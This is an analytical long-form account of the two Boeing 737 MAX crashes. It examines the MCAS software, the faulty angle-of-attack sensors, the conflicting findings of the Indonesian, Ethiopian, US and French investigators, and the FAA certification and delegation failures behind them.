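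The false angle also caused errors in the airspeed and altitude shown on the same side of the cockpit, because the computers use the angle to correct those readings. Soon after takeoff, the captain's display showed an altitude of 340 feet and the first officer's showed 570. The first officer asked the controller what altitude the radar screen showed. The controller answered 900 feet while the two displays showed 790 and 1,040, so the answer didn't help the pilots decide which display to believe.

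The flaps finished retracting about two minutes after takeoff, and MCAS moved the tail from 6.1 units to 3.8 over about ten seconds. A unit is one degree, and a lower number means more nose-down. Eight seconds into the movement, the captain asked for the flaps to be extended again. Three seconds later, the recorder registered five seconds of nose-up trim from the switches on the control wheel, and this brought the tail back to 4.7 units. The aircraft descended at up to 3,570 feet a minute and lost about 600 feet.

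Extending the flaps disabled MCAS, but the pilots could not have known that, because neither their manual nor their training mentioned the system. When they raised the flaps again, the nose-down movements returned. For several minutes the captain trimmed against each one and kept the aircraft flying. Then he handed control to the first officer, who trimmed for shorter periods. Neither pilot had cut the power to the trim motor, and the nose-down movements added up until the aircraft dived into the sea about a minute after the handover.

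### The flight that survived

The aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the previous evening with the same error from the same sensor. The captain's column shook on that flight too, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain compared the instruments, decided that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit.

The captain eventually moved the stabilizer trim switches to "cutout", which removes power from the motor that drives the tail. When he restored the power, the trouble came back. He cut it again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

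This gave investigators something close to a controlled experiment. The aircraft, the sensor and the size of the error were the same, and the nose-down movements stopped when the crew cut the power. A jammed or broken tail would not have behaved like that. The computer was ordering the movements on both flights because of a bad reading from one sensor.

The Denpasar crew's incomplete report also made the next flight more dangerous. KNKT found that after landing, the crew reported some of the faults but not the shaking column or their use of the cutout switches. The mechanics in Jakarta therefore worked on the airspeed and altitude symptoms, and the next crew had no written warning that the aircraft had pushed its own nose down. An alert called AOA DISAGREE should have directed the pilots and mechanics to the sensors. It did not appear because the software wrongly linked it to an optional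 display that only about a fifth of airlines had chosen.

### Where the bad sensor came from

The trouble had started on 26 October with a different sensor. On a flight from Tianjin in China, warning flags appeared instead of the speed and altitude on the captain's display. The problem came back, and on 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. A laboratory later examined the old sensor and found a broken wire in a coil.

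The aircraft could detect that kind of failure. Its computers rejected a sensor's signal if the voltage fell to zero, the strength was out of range, or the angle was beyond the vane's mechanical stops. The engineer had unknowingly replaced the faulty sensor with one that read 21° too high, an error that passed all these checks.

Satcom Guru's *Angle of Attack Failure Modes* (2018), an independent analysis published within two months of the crash, had already reported that the difference varied while the aircraft taxied slowly but held at about 22° in the air on both flights. A vane needs airflow to line it up, so the variation on the ground means little. The steady difference in flight suggests that the vane moved normally but measured from the wrong zero point.

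The replacement was a used part from another 737. Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, had overhauled it in 2017. The Indonesian investigators thought the company had probably introduced the error while calibrating the sensor with a test instrument that could be switched between absolute and relative angles. With the switch set to relative, a technician could miscalibrate the sensor and still get a satisfactory result. The FAA revoked the company's repair certificate on the day Indonesia published its report.

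The installation test in Denpasar should have caught the error. According to FlightGlobal's *Lion 737 Max inquiry uncertain over swapped sensor*, the engineer used an alternative method that took readings from another computer. He told investigators that the result had been satisfactory, but he had not recorded the angles, although his company's procedures required it. When Boeing and the NTSB later repeated the method with a sensor they knew to be wrong, the sensor failed the test. Without the recorded angles, the KNKT could not determine whether the engineer had done the test improperly or something unexplained had happened.

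### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Both angle-of-attack readings were normal during flight 302's takeoff. The left one went wrong just after liftoff, and the recording ended exactly 300 seconds later.

| Seconds after the sensor failed | What the recorders registered |
|---|---|
| 0 | The left reading departs from the right and soon reaches 74.5°, against about 15° on the right. The captain's column begins to shake. |
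| 12 and 17 | The captain tries to engage the autopilot and fails. |
| 39 | The autopilot engages. It disconnects 33 seconds later. |
| 76 | The flaps are up. MCAS moves the tail for 9 seconds, from 4.6 units to 2.1. |
| 90 | The captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds, to 2.3 units. |
| 98 | MCAS activates again. Six seconds later the captain begins a 9-second nose-up input. |
| 114 | The first officer moves the trim switches to cutout. |
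| 119 | MCAS orders a third movement, but the tail stays still. |
| 157 | The overspeed warning starts and does not stop. |
| 183–192 | The first officer tries to turn the trim wheel by hand and reports that it is not working. |
| 267 | The crew has restored electric trim. The captain makes two very short nose-up inputs. |
| 277 | MCAS moves the tail for about 5 seconds, from 2.3 units to 1. |
| 300 | The recording ends with the nose more than 40° down. |

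The recorder had no channel for the cutout switches either. The Ethiopian bureau inferred their position from the third MCAS command, which did not move the stabilizer, so its motor had no power. The crew had therefore taken the step that saved the Denpasar flight, 38 seconds after MCAS first activated.

For the next two and a half minutes the pilots pulled on their columns with an average force of 94 pounds. The captain then said the pitch was "not enough" and then "put them up", and the voice recorder picked up a click like the switches going back to normal. The bureau thought the pilots could no longer bear the load and wanted the electric trim back. They used it only briefly, and five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time.

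### The evidence for grounding the aircraft

Regulators had none of this detail when they grounded the MAX. China did so on 11 March 2019, the day after the crash, and the European regulator followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA still said its review showed no basis for grounding the aircraft. Searchers had found both recorders on 11 March, but the memory units were damaged and had to go to a specialist laboratory in France.

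Evidence from two other sources changed the FAA's position. Flight 302 had broadcast its altitude and position at least several times a minute, and satellites had picked up the signals. Once analysts had refined the data, they could see that the aircraft had climbed and descended erratically after takeoff, much as flight 610 had. Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, cited this resemblance when he closed Canadian airspace to the MAX on 13 March, but said it was not conclusive.

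The second piece of evidence was the jackscrew, the long threaded rod that raises and lowers the front of the horizontal tail. Searchers recovered it from the crater. A jackscrew tends to stay where it last stopped, so investigators could tell from its position that the tail's final setting was strongly nose-down. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX later on 13 March, citing the refined satellite track and new evidence from the wreckage about the crashed plane's configuration.

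The track showed a struggle for control and the jackscrew showed the tail's final position, but neither clue identified MCAS as the cause of the struggle or of the tail's movement. Together they made it hard to believe that the second accident was unrelated to the first, which was reason enough to ground the plane. The recorders later confirmed the inference, showing the tail at about one unit when the data ended.

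### The four-second assumption

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. Its safety assessment assumed that pilots would notice the nose dropping, pull back on the control column, and use the trim to relieve the force on it. If necessary, they would then use the checklist for a runaway stabilizer, a tail surface that keeps moving without a command. Boeing expected pilots to start responding within about four seconds.

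On flight 610, the first nose-up trim came 11 seconds after MCAS began to move the tail. On flight 302, it came after 14 seconds the first time MCAS activated and six seconds the second time. Comparing these times with the response time Boeing assumed is slightly unfair to the company, because both captains were already pulling on the column before they touched the trim switches, and that counts as a response. But pulling did not stop MCAS as it stops nose-down trim on other 737s, because the designers had disabled that feature, which would have defeated the system's purpose. The Denpasar crew, who survived, took more than three minutes to decide to use the cutout switches.

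Boeing had a warning about MCAS in 2012. The House Transportation Committee found that one of the company's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator that year, and judged the result catastrophic.

Delay was dangerous because each MCAS activation added to the last. One full activation moved the tail about 2.5 degrees in nine seconds. On flight 302 the captain's first trim input recovered only 0.2 degrees of that. France's accident bureau, the BEA, pointed out in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* that his second input was long enough to undo the second activation but not the first. So when the first officer cut power to the trim motor, as the checklist required, the tail stayed in a badly nose-down position, and the crew could then move it only with a hand wheel.

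The Ethiopian investigators tested the trim wheel on a Boeing rig. Long extracts from their analysis appear in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The rig could simulate a tail no more than 1.5 units out of trim at 340 knots, but the accident aircraft was 2.7 units out at about that speed. The wheel needs 15 turns per unit, so the first officer would have had to make about 40 turns, compared with 22 or 23 in the rig's hardest case. Testers found even one full turn extremely difficult. In a simulator, crews could not land with the tail stuck where it had been on flight 302.

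The NTSB reported in September 2019 that when Boeing tested pilots' reactions in simulations, it reproduced the tail movement but not the false reading that would cause it. The test pilots therefore had an easier task than the accident crews, because they did not have to deal with a shaking column, conflicting airspeeds and multiple alerts before noticing the trim.

The assumption that pilots would stop a false MCAS activation within seconds mattered as much as the sensor, because it made relying on a single sensor seem acceptable. Airliner sensors do fail, through bad repairs, ice or birds, and designers have to allow for it. If pilots reacted in time, a false activation would have limited consequences. Otherwise, one failed sensor could destroy the aircraft, and certification rules don't allow a single failure to do that. Boeing's later fix addressed both the reliance on one sensor and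 the assumption about pilots. Boeing said MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed and only once per event, and that pilots would always be able to overpower it with the control column.

### Where the accident authorities disagreed

Indonesia's KNKT spread responsibility widely, listing nine contributing factors in its report. Five concern the aircraft and its documents: the wrong assumptions about pilots, the acceptance of a single sensor based on those assumptions, the single-sensor design itself, the lack of guidance on MCAS, and the missing AOA DISAGREE alert. Two concern the sensor's calibration and its installation test. Another is the Denpasar crew's incomplete report. The last is the accident crew's difficulty managing the alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the radio calls, which the investigators linked to weaknesses already noted in the pilots' training.

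Euronews (2019) summarised this as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. Others focused mainly on Boeing. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) quoted Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, who called the report "the final nail" confirming that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design.

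Ethiopia's list of causes is much narrower. It names MCAS, acting on a false reading, as the probable cause and describes it as "unrecoverable". The contributing factors all concern the system's design, its missing alert, or what Boeing did and did not tell pilots, and none concerns the actions of the crew or the airline. In its analysis, the Ethiopian bureau also attributed the sensor's failure to electrical defects from the factory.

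The NTSB and the BEA both accepted the findings about MCAS and objected to what was missing.

| Authority and accident | Why the reading was false | What the authority concluded about the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| KNKT, flight 610 | A miscalibrated replacement sensor | Poor coordination and handling contributed, in a very difficult situation. |
| Ethiopian bureau, flight 302 | Probably an electrical defect from production | MCAS made control impossible. |
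| NTSB, flight 302 | Impact with a foreign object, most likely a bird | Poor use of trim and thrust was a cause alongside MCAS. |
| BEA, flight 302 | Impact with a foreign object, most likely a bird | Inadequate actions contributed, especially before MCAS activated. |

National interest does not fully explain the disagreement. Ethiopia had a state-owned airline to protect, and the NTSB represented the country that built the aircraft. But France is the home of Airbus, Boeing's main rival, so a wish to shield Boeing does not explain why French investigators sided with the Americans. The BEA also complained that Ethiopia had published the cockpit transcript without passages that showed how much trouble the first officer was in. If that is true, the Ethiopian bureau that established the role of MCAS also withheld evidence about the crew.

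### The case against the pilots

There is a serious case against the crew of flight 302 that doesn't require supposing, as some American politicians did, that foreign pilots are worse. It starts before MCAS activated. When the column shakes, pilots are supposed to disconnect the autopilot and the autothrottle, the system that sets engine power, and lower the nose. When the two airspeed readings disagree, pilots are supposed to follow another checklist, switching off both systems and, with the flaps out, setting a 10° climb and 80 per cent power. The captain lowered the nose but tried three times to engage the autopilot, and he left the autothrottle on. The engines stayed at takeoff power, about 94 per cent, for the rest of the flight.

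High speed made the problem worse because the air pressed harder on a tail that was already out of position. The aircraft passed its limit of 340 knots and reached about 375. Until the first officer cut power to the electric trim, the captain could have countered MCAS with his thumb switches, which override it immediately. In simulators, pilots found it instinctive to keep trimming until the force was gone. Unlike the Lion Air pilots, the crew also had instructions on this failure, which Boeing and the FAA had sent out four months earlier. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's view that proper management of the event under existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane".

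The Ethiopian reply, as AeroInside reproduces it, is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. The captain's display showed a dangerously low speed in red and the control column shook, while the airspeed number on the display kept climbing. Nobody had told pilots that a bad angle-of-attack reading could stop the autothrottle from reducing power after takeoff, and no warning appeared when this happened. Following Boeing's guidance, the airline had trained its pilots for stalls with the autopilot already engaged, but never for a stall warning at takeoff.

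Even the attempts to use the autopilot make some sense, because the bulletin issued after the Lion Air crash described the failure as occurring in manual flight, and MCAS did not operate while the autopilot was on. The captain may have been trying to escape that failure, though nothing on the voice recorder confirms this.

The bulletin mentioned only in a note that pilots could use electric trim before cutting its power. The basic drill they had practised was to cut the power at once and turn the trim wheel by hand, which is more or less what the crew did. The NTSB replies that Boeing answered the airline's questions in December 2018 and clearly advised using the cutout switches. This helps the NTSB's case less than it should, because the crew used the switches and then could not move the wheel.

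The Ethiopian bureau's defence on speed is weak, though. It argued that air speed did not make the wheel so hard to turn, because the wheel was also very stiff at 220 knots. That shows that slowing down might not have been enough, but the higher speed could still have made the wheel harder to turn. For a given tail position, the load from the air rises with the square of the speed, so it is about 2.4 times as great at 340 knots as at 220.

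It seems fair to count the handling of thrust and trim as a cause of the second crash. Better handling would probably have saved the aircraft, and Ethiopia's word "unrecoverable" is wrong for about the first minute after MCAS activated. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later held senior safety posts at Delta and Airbus, says Ethiopia's report missed safety lessons by leaving the crew out. It could have examined, for example, why a first officer with 361 flight hours was dealing with this, or whether pilots had learned anything from bulletins sent to their tablets. The BEA wanted the bulletin issue listed as a contributing factor.

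Pilot error can't explain the crashes in place of the design. Three airline crews are known to have faced a false MCAS activation in service. Two lost their aircraft, and the third, which had an extra pilot in the cockpit, still took minutes to work out what to do. Boeing had relied on ordinary pilots to respond quickly and correctly as part of the system's protection. That protection failed in two of the three cases, so the pilots' mistakes are also evidence that Boeing was wrong to rely on it.

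### A bird or a factory defect?

The Ethiopian investigators blamed production defects as well as MCAS. They wrote that these defects had caused the sensors to fail on both aircraft, and that neither crash would have happened without them. Ed Pierson, a former manager at Boeing's 737 factory, had been making a similar argument in public. The investigators' evidence was the Ethiopian aircraft's maintenance log. Within three weeks of its delivery in November 2018, pilots reported that altitude and climb readings were erratic and that the aircraft rolled with the autopilot on. Three days before the crash, the auxiliary power unit, a small backup engine in the tail, shut itself down. A power socket beside the captain had also stopped working. The Ethiopian bureau said that a bird strike could not explain any of these faults.

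The log has little bearing on what happened to the left sensor just after takeoff. The flight-instrument faults in it date from early December, and nobody reported them again in the following three months. In one of them, the readings jumped on both pilots' displays, which does not point to the left sensor. The bureau showed no electrical path from the socket or the power unit to the sensor's vane.

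The theory fails for Lion Air because the sensor that gave MCAS false readings on flight 610 was a second-hand replacement that an engineer had fitted the day before. The bureau objected that a miscalibrated sensor could not account for the warnings on earlier flights, but a broken wire in the original sensor explains at least some of them. The break may well have been a manufacturing defect, but that sensor was no longer on the aircraft when it crashed.

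The evidence for a bird strike comes mostly from the flight data recorder. Collins Aerospace, which made the sensor, reviewed its possible failures and found that no internal fault matched the data, but earlier bird strikes that had broken off part of a vane did. A warning that the left vane's heater had lost current came on four seconds after the angle reading went wrong. The monitoring circuit takes three to five seconds to react, so the heater and the angle reading failed at almost the same moment. An object that broke the vane would also have cut the heater wires inside it. A power supply fault could have stopped the heater, but anyone proposing this would also have to explain why the angle reading jumped to 74.5° and remained electrically valid.

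Investigators never found the bird or the missing piece of vane. The bureau's team walked about 3,000 feet of runway and its edges, and staff responsible for removing dead animals told them they had found none. According to the NTSB's comments, quoted by AeroInside, the team searched eight days after the accident and left out the area around the taxiway where the reading had gone wrong. Birds were a danger at the airport. Ethiopia's own investigators had found that an eagle wrecked an engine of a Boeing 767 there in November 2018.

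Some of the bureau's complaints deserve an answer. Collins had an interest in clearing its product, and it did not examine how Boeing had installed and tested the wiring. The bureau also reported that Boeing had told the NTSB about an error in its original hazard analysis of the sensor, and that nobody told Ethiopia for four months. A broken vane is still the much more likely explanation, but without the vane itself, this is an inference from the data.

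## Why Boeing and the FAA left the MCAS hazard in place

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test flight on which the software worked against the pilot's trim, one engineer raised the danger of false sensor readings and another asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. Boeing's test pilots and other colleagues thought crews would cope. The engineer who raised the danger of false readings also approved work on the FAA's behalf, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that this engineer did not pass the concern to the agency. In March 2017 the FAA certified the aircraft with MCAS still vulnerable to a single sensor failure and able to activate repeatedly.

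### An old aircraft with new engines

Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010 with engines expected to cut fuel use by up to 15 per cent. Boeing was at first inclined to respond with an entirely new aircraft, and the head of its airliner business told employees in January 2011 that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned Boeing's chief executive that it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By the end of August Boeing had launched the re-engined 737 with commitments for 496 aircraft. An industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

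Boeing's decision to fit larger engines to the 737 was commercially reasonable and did not make the crashes inevitable. But because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher on the wing. This changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added MCAS to compensate.

Boeing also promised airlines that their 737 pilots could move to the MAX without training in a simulator. The FAA grades the training for such a move from level A, which can be as little as reading a document, to level E. Boeing aimed for level B, in this case no more than 16 hours on a computer. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that level B was a "design objective" of the programme.

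Southwest Airlines' December 2011 contract required Boeing to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 MAXs on firm order in early 2017 and options on 191 more, so the clause put between $200 million and nearly $400 million at stake. A $1 million cut was only 7 or 8 per cent of the $12 million to $15 million that Moody's, the credit-rating agency, estimated Boeing was making on each MAX. The promise that pilots would not need simulator training was probably worth more as a selling point to every other airline that already flew 737s.

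Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots would not need simulator training, two years before the FAA decided the question. In August 2016 the agency provisionally agreed to level B training, which does not require a simulator, and estimated that it would take about two hours.

### How MCAS grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where the MAX might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling requirements. The software could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees to change how heavy the control column felt to the pilot.

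Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the head of the MAX programme, approved an extension of MCAS to cover this. Air pushes less hard on the tail at low speed, so MCAS had to move the tail further to get the same effect, and the limit rose to 2.5 degrees. The extension also meant that MCAS could activate in ordinary straight flight, still relying on the reading from one vane.

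Boeing did not redo its safety analysis. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the international panel that the FAA convened after the crashes, traced MCAS through its successive versions.

| Version of the MCAS requirements | What changed | Safety analysis the panel found |
|---|---|---|
| Revision C | High-speed values only, as on an Air Force tanker | Boeing analysed single and multiple failures. |
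| Revision D, early 2016 | Boeing added low-speed values during flight tests. | None documented |
| Revision E | The version the FAA certified | None documented |

Boeing did not revise the analysis because it considered high speed the more dangerous case. A given tail movement does have more effect at high speed. But the new version of MCAS could move the tail four times as far, by 2.5 degrees. If it does this soon after takeoff and the aircraft then accelerates, the pilots have to deal with the larger movement at high speed.

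The higher limit also made it much more important for pilots to respond quickly. MCAS moved the tail at 0.27 degrees a second, so one activation under the old limit would have ended after just over two seconds, before most pilots had worked out what was happening. Under the new limit, an activation lasted about nine seconds. The tail would have moved only a little over one degree in the four seconds that Boeing allowed for a response.

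In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation of the earlier version of MCAS, and called the result "catastrophic". With the later version, a pilot that slow would not have responded until a whole activation had finished. The test involved one pilot in one session, so it is weak evidence of how long a typical crew would need, but it was still a good reason to test more crews before making the software stronger.

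Boeing's engineers restated the test result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Yet Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the extension, he had not known about the test, that MCAS used a single sensor, or that it could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers. He was responsible for approving the main design decisions but supervised none of those engineers: "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me".

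### Why the failure analysis missed the single sensor

When Boeing assessed bad angle-of-attack readings, it chose to analyse only the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. It rated this combination as potentially catastrophic and extremely improbable. Because catastrophic was already the worst rating, Boeing didn't revisit the analysis when it added MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticised this method because analysing a rare double failure did not show what a single false reading would do. A single false reading is much more common, and it was enough to activate MCAS.

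Boeing also made a generous assumption when it calculated the risk of an MCAS failure. A failure that the company rated "hazardous", one grade below catastrophic, had to be rarer than one in 10 million. Boeing assumed that an airliner flies outside its normal range of speeds and manoeuvres only one time in a thousand, and multiplied that figure by the chance of MCAS failing. MCAS could then fail as often as one time in 10,000 and still meet the requirement. The panel thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights and did not belong in this calculation. Both accident aircraft were making an ordinary climb after takeoff, so the rarity of extreme manoeuvres did not protect them.

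Boeing reasoned that several MCAS activations were no worse than one, because the crew would trim the aircraft back to normal after each. FAA guidance supported this assumption. When an engineer asked about repeated activations in June 2016, a colleague replied that they didn't think it was a safety matter, except that a pilot struggling against MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", which described the danger quite accurately.

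The panel also found that Boeing had departed from its own instructions for safe design, which were to remove a hazard, or add protective features or warnings, before relying on the pilot. MCAS did not compare the two sensors and had no effective limit on the total movement it could command. It had inherited this simple design from the speed trim system, the older 737 software it was part of.

### Nobody at the FAA had the whole picture

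Under the FAA's rules, the review of a modified aircraft focuses on the parts that change and the parts those changes affect. The angle-of-attack sensors on the MAX were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them. The review therefore gave no one a reason to re-examine the sensors, even though a sensor fault that had been a nuisance on the older aircraft could now cause MCAS to move the tail. The panel recommended that the FAA also examine the parts that affect the changed ones.

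The paperwork made the connection even harder to see. Boeing mostly revised documents from the previous 737, which left the description of MCAS scattered among several of them. It did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed extension. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design, and the assumptions behind the analysis stayed in Boeing's internal documents. Boeing also never put MCAS forward for tests of how pilots would interact with it, because a version was already flying on the tanker and Boeing did not consider the software new.

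The FAA's pilot-training specialists worked separately from its engineers and knew even less about the system. The draft manual for crews mentioned MCAS. On 30 March 2016, hours after Teal and Leverkuhn approved the more powerful version, Mark Forkner, then Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let the company remove the references to it. The officials agreed, and did not learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

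The panel said that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS". Different groups had heard about different parts of it. The Department of Transportation Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* supports this account. It found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's MCAS safety assessments until after the first crash, and that gaps in communication made the problem worse.

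### Delegation

Federal law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified private parties, and the agency had authorised Boeing to do such work through a unit of Boeing employees. Boeing first writes certification plans, which set out the rules an aircraft must meet and how the company will show that it meets them. The FAA decides which plans and findings to keep for its own engineers. The rest go to authorised representatives, Boeing employees who examine the evidence and approve it on the FAA's behalf. A dedicated FAA office oversees the unit and does the work the agency has kept.

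The case for delegation is strong. Boeing's specialists know the aircraft far better than any outsider, and its delegated unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA's office had 45. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form, and airliners built under such systems had been having fatal crashes only about once in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety, as long as the regulator stays closely involved.

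The FAA was not closely involved in the parts of the MAX's certification that mattered. It delegated acceptance of about 40 per cent of the certification plans at the start, and more as the project went on. At first it kept responsibility for accepting the safety documents that covered MCAS, but it later delegated that too. Only 24 of the 45 people in its Boeing office were engineers. Each aircraft programme had two technical staff, and some of them were new to the job. The audit found that the staffing shortage persisted after the crashes, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

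Boeing's procedures discouraged its representatives from taking doubts directly to the FAA. A representative had to try to settle a doubt inside the company first. Representatives could contact the FAA directly only to clarify an accepted method of showing compliance, and they then had to give Boeing's unit a summary of the conversation.

At least four representatives knew about the 10-second test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The committee acknowledged that staying silent did not always break a rule. That is probably the most damaging thing about the silence, because a representative could find the central weakness in MCAS, ask colleagues about it, accept their answer and still have done everything the system required.

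The NTSB had warned the FAA about these problems in November 2014. After investigating two battery fires aboard Boeing 787s, it found that FAA oversight was inadequate, that Boeing's safety assessment relied on flawed assumptions, and that representatives had missed critical deficiencies.

The panel believed that the design would probably have been safer if the FAA's own engineers had been involved. If they had understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special review of its unusual use of the tail. The review could have shown that the tail was able to overpower the elevator, the hinged surface that pilots move with the column.

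Later events make this less certain. In January 2019, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA's Boeing office began its first detailed review of MCAS. Now fully informed about the system, the office wrote in a draft dated 8 February that it had found no breach of the rules and nothing that required corrective action, although it questioned some assumptions. Boeing was already working on new software by then. FAA managers had also faced objections over the MAX's rudder cable, which fragments from a bursting engine could cut. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, objected to the way the managers proposed to approve it, but the managers approved it anyway. The cable played no part in the crashes, but the episode suggests that an FAA engineer who objected to MCAS might well have been overruled.

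### How much did commercial pressure decide?

Ample evidence shows that Boeing was in a hurry and focused on money, but it does not establish that either pressure changed anyone's decisions about MCAS. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. The company rewarded Teal with restricted stock options after the MAX's first flight. Between 2013 and 2019, it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares.

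The best evidence that commercial pressure contributed is Boeing's own record of a meeting in June 2013. Staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system because, according to the minutes, presenting it as something new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Cost also comes up in a related entry. An authorised representative, acting for the FAA, concurred. The decision plausibly reduced the scrutiny that MCAS received.

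Boeing rejected another safety feature in the same year, and that decision is almost as well documented. An engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, a computed value that can be compared with the measured one, as on the 787. Managers turned it down because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. Synthetic airspeed might have helped both accident crews decide which airspeed display to believe, but on its own it would not have stopped MCAS from acting on data from a broken vane.

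The removal of MCAS from the manual is harder to judge. It fit Boeing's goal of avoiding simulator training for pilots, and the timing looks bad, but the committee could not establish whether the people who requested the removal had coordinated with those who approved the redesign.

Boeing also cut 2,000 hours from its avionics testing in 2012 to save money, but nobody has shown that those hours would have exposed the MCAS problem. Boeing extended MCAS for a technical reason, the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites no document in which someone chose a single sensor to save money or time. This leaves a gap in the evidence for the simplest explanation, that Boeing knowingly traded safety for profit.

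In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who replied, 39 per cent said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The survey covered the representatives generally, so it can't explain what any particular engineer did about MCAS. But the FAA's Boeing office had also found undue pressure after interviewing representatives, and the international panel saw signs of it.

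Boeing had promised that pilots would not need simulator training, and the documents indicate that this promise shaped how the company described MCAS. This mattered because so much of the FAA's review depended on Boeing's descriptions. The documents do not establish that financial motives determined the software's design.

### Did the certification follow the rules?

Boeing and the FAA said the certification complied with the rules, and reviewers with no interest in protecting them supported that claim. The Department of Transportation Inspector General concluded that both had followed the established process. The international panel found that they had followed the rules for deciding which standards applied to the MAX, and that the aircraft qualified as a modified 737 under the guidance of the time.

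The panel was less sure that the aircraft met all of those standards. It could not determine how Boeing had shown compliance with a rule on autopilots, given that the MAX's autopilot stayed on during a stall warning. It also thought that MCAS and related features might count as a stall identification system. If so, the design was contrary to FAA guidance, because a single failure could trigger the system by mistake. The panel asked the FAA to review both points and did not itself declare a violation.

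The defence fails for the AOA DISAGREE alert, which Boeing discovered in August 2017 did not work on most MAXs. Boeing planned to wait until 2020 to correct the software, and told neither the FAA nor the airlines about the fault until after the Lion Air crash. By then it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The law did not itself require the alert, but the FAA's acting head later confirmed that once the alert was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft.

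The most important weakness in the defence concerns the assumption that the crew would respond within four seconds. MCAS could rely on a single sensor only because Boeing rated a false activation as less than catastrophic, and that rating depended on a quick response. If Boeing had used the time its own test pilot took to respond, the design could not have passed.

Boeing had followed the FAA's guidance, which allowed a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three to react. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second. But the guidance was for test pilots, who know that a fault is coming. The panel found no studies to support it and traced the three seconds to the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Research on airline pilots had found much longer delays, even when the pilots expected something to go wrong.

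So Boeing may well have complied with the rules on this point, but it relied on an assumption that it had reason to doubt and that the FAA had never properly checked. The rules did not require Boeing to disclose the test. That is a weak defence of the certification, though it does mean that Boeing was not solely to blame.

### Fifteen more crashes

In December 2018, about six weeks after the Lion Air crash, FAA staff estimated that without a correction to MCAS the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. That is just over 190 deaths per crash, or everyone on a nearly full aircraft. Such estimates multiply the fleet's future flying by the expected rate of the fault, the chance that the fault ends in a crash, and the number of people on board.

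The estimated chance of a crash again depended on the pilots. Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House committee, said at a December 2019 hearing that the FAA had assumed 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within 10 seconds. The predicted number of crashes is very sensitive to this assumption. If the FAA had assumed that one crew in ten would fail instead of one in a hundred, the same calculation would have predicted 150 crashes.

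The estimate of fifteen crashes covered decades of flying by a fleet that Boeing had mostly not built yet, so it was a weaker reason to ground the aircraft than it may sound. If the roughly 3,600 MAXs on order at certification each flew for 30 years, fifteen crashes would mean one for every 7,200 years of service by a single aircraft. About 250 were flying when Lion Air 610 crashed. On these figures, the chance of another crash before 10 March 2019 was a little over 1 per cent.

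That helps explain how the FAA could produce such a number and let the aircraft fly while Boeing prepared new software. The agency's policy tolerated some risk while a manufacturer worked on a correction. It had also sent pilots an emergency directive on 7 November, after deleting a reference to MCAS from the draft. When critics later asked why it had not grounded the MAX, it said it had lacked the data to justify doing so.

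The weak point was again the confidence that pilots could handle a false activation. That same December, Boeing told the FAA that before certification it had not tested in a simulator how a crew would be affected by a combination of failures leading to a false activation. It also admitted that it had not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 changes. By then two crews had faced a false activation in service, and one had lost the aircraft. Neither crew had the directive, so their experience was an imperfect guide to how later crews would do, but it gave little reason for confidence.

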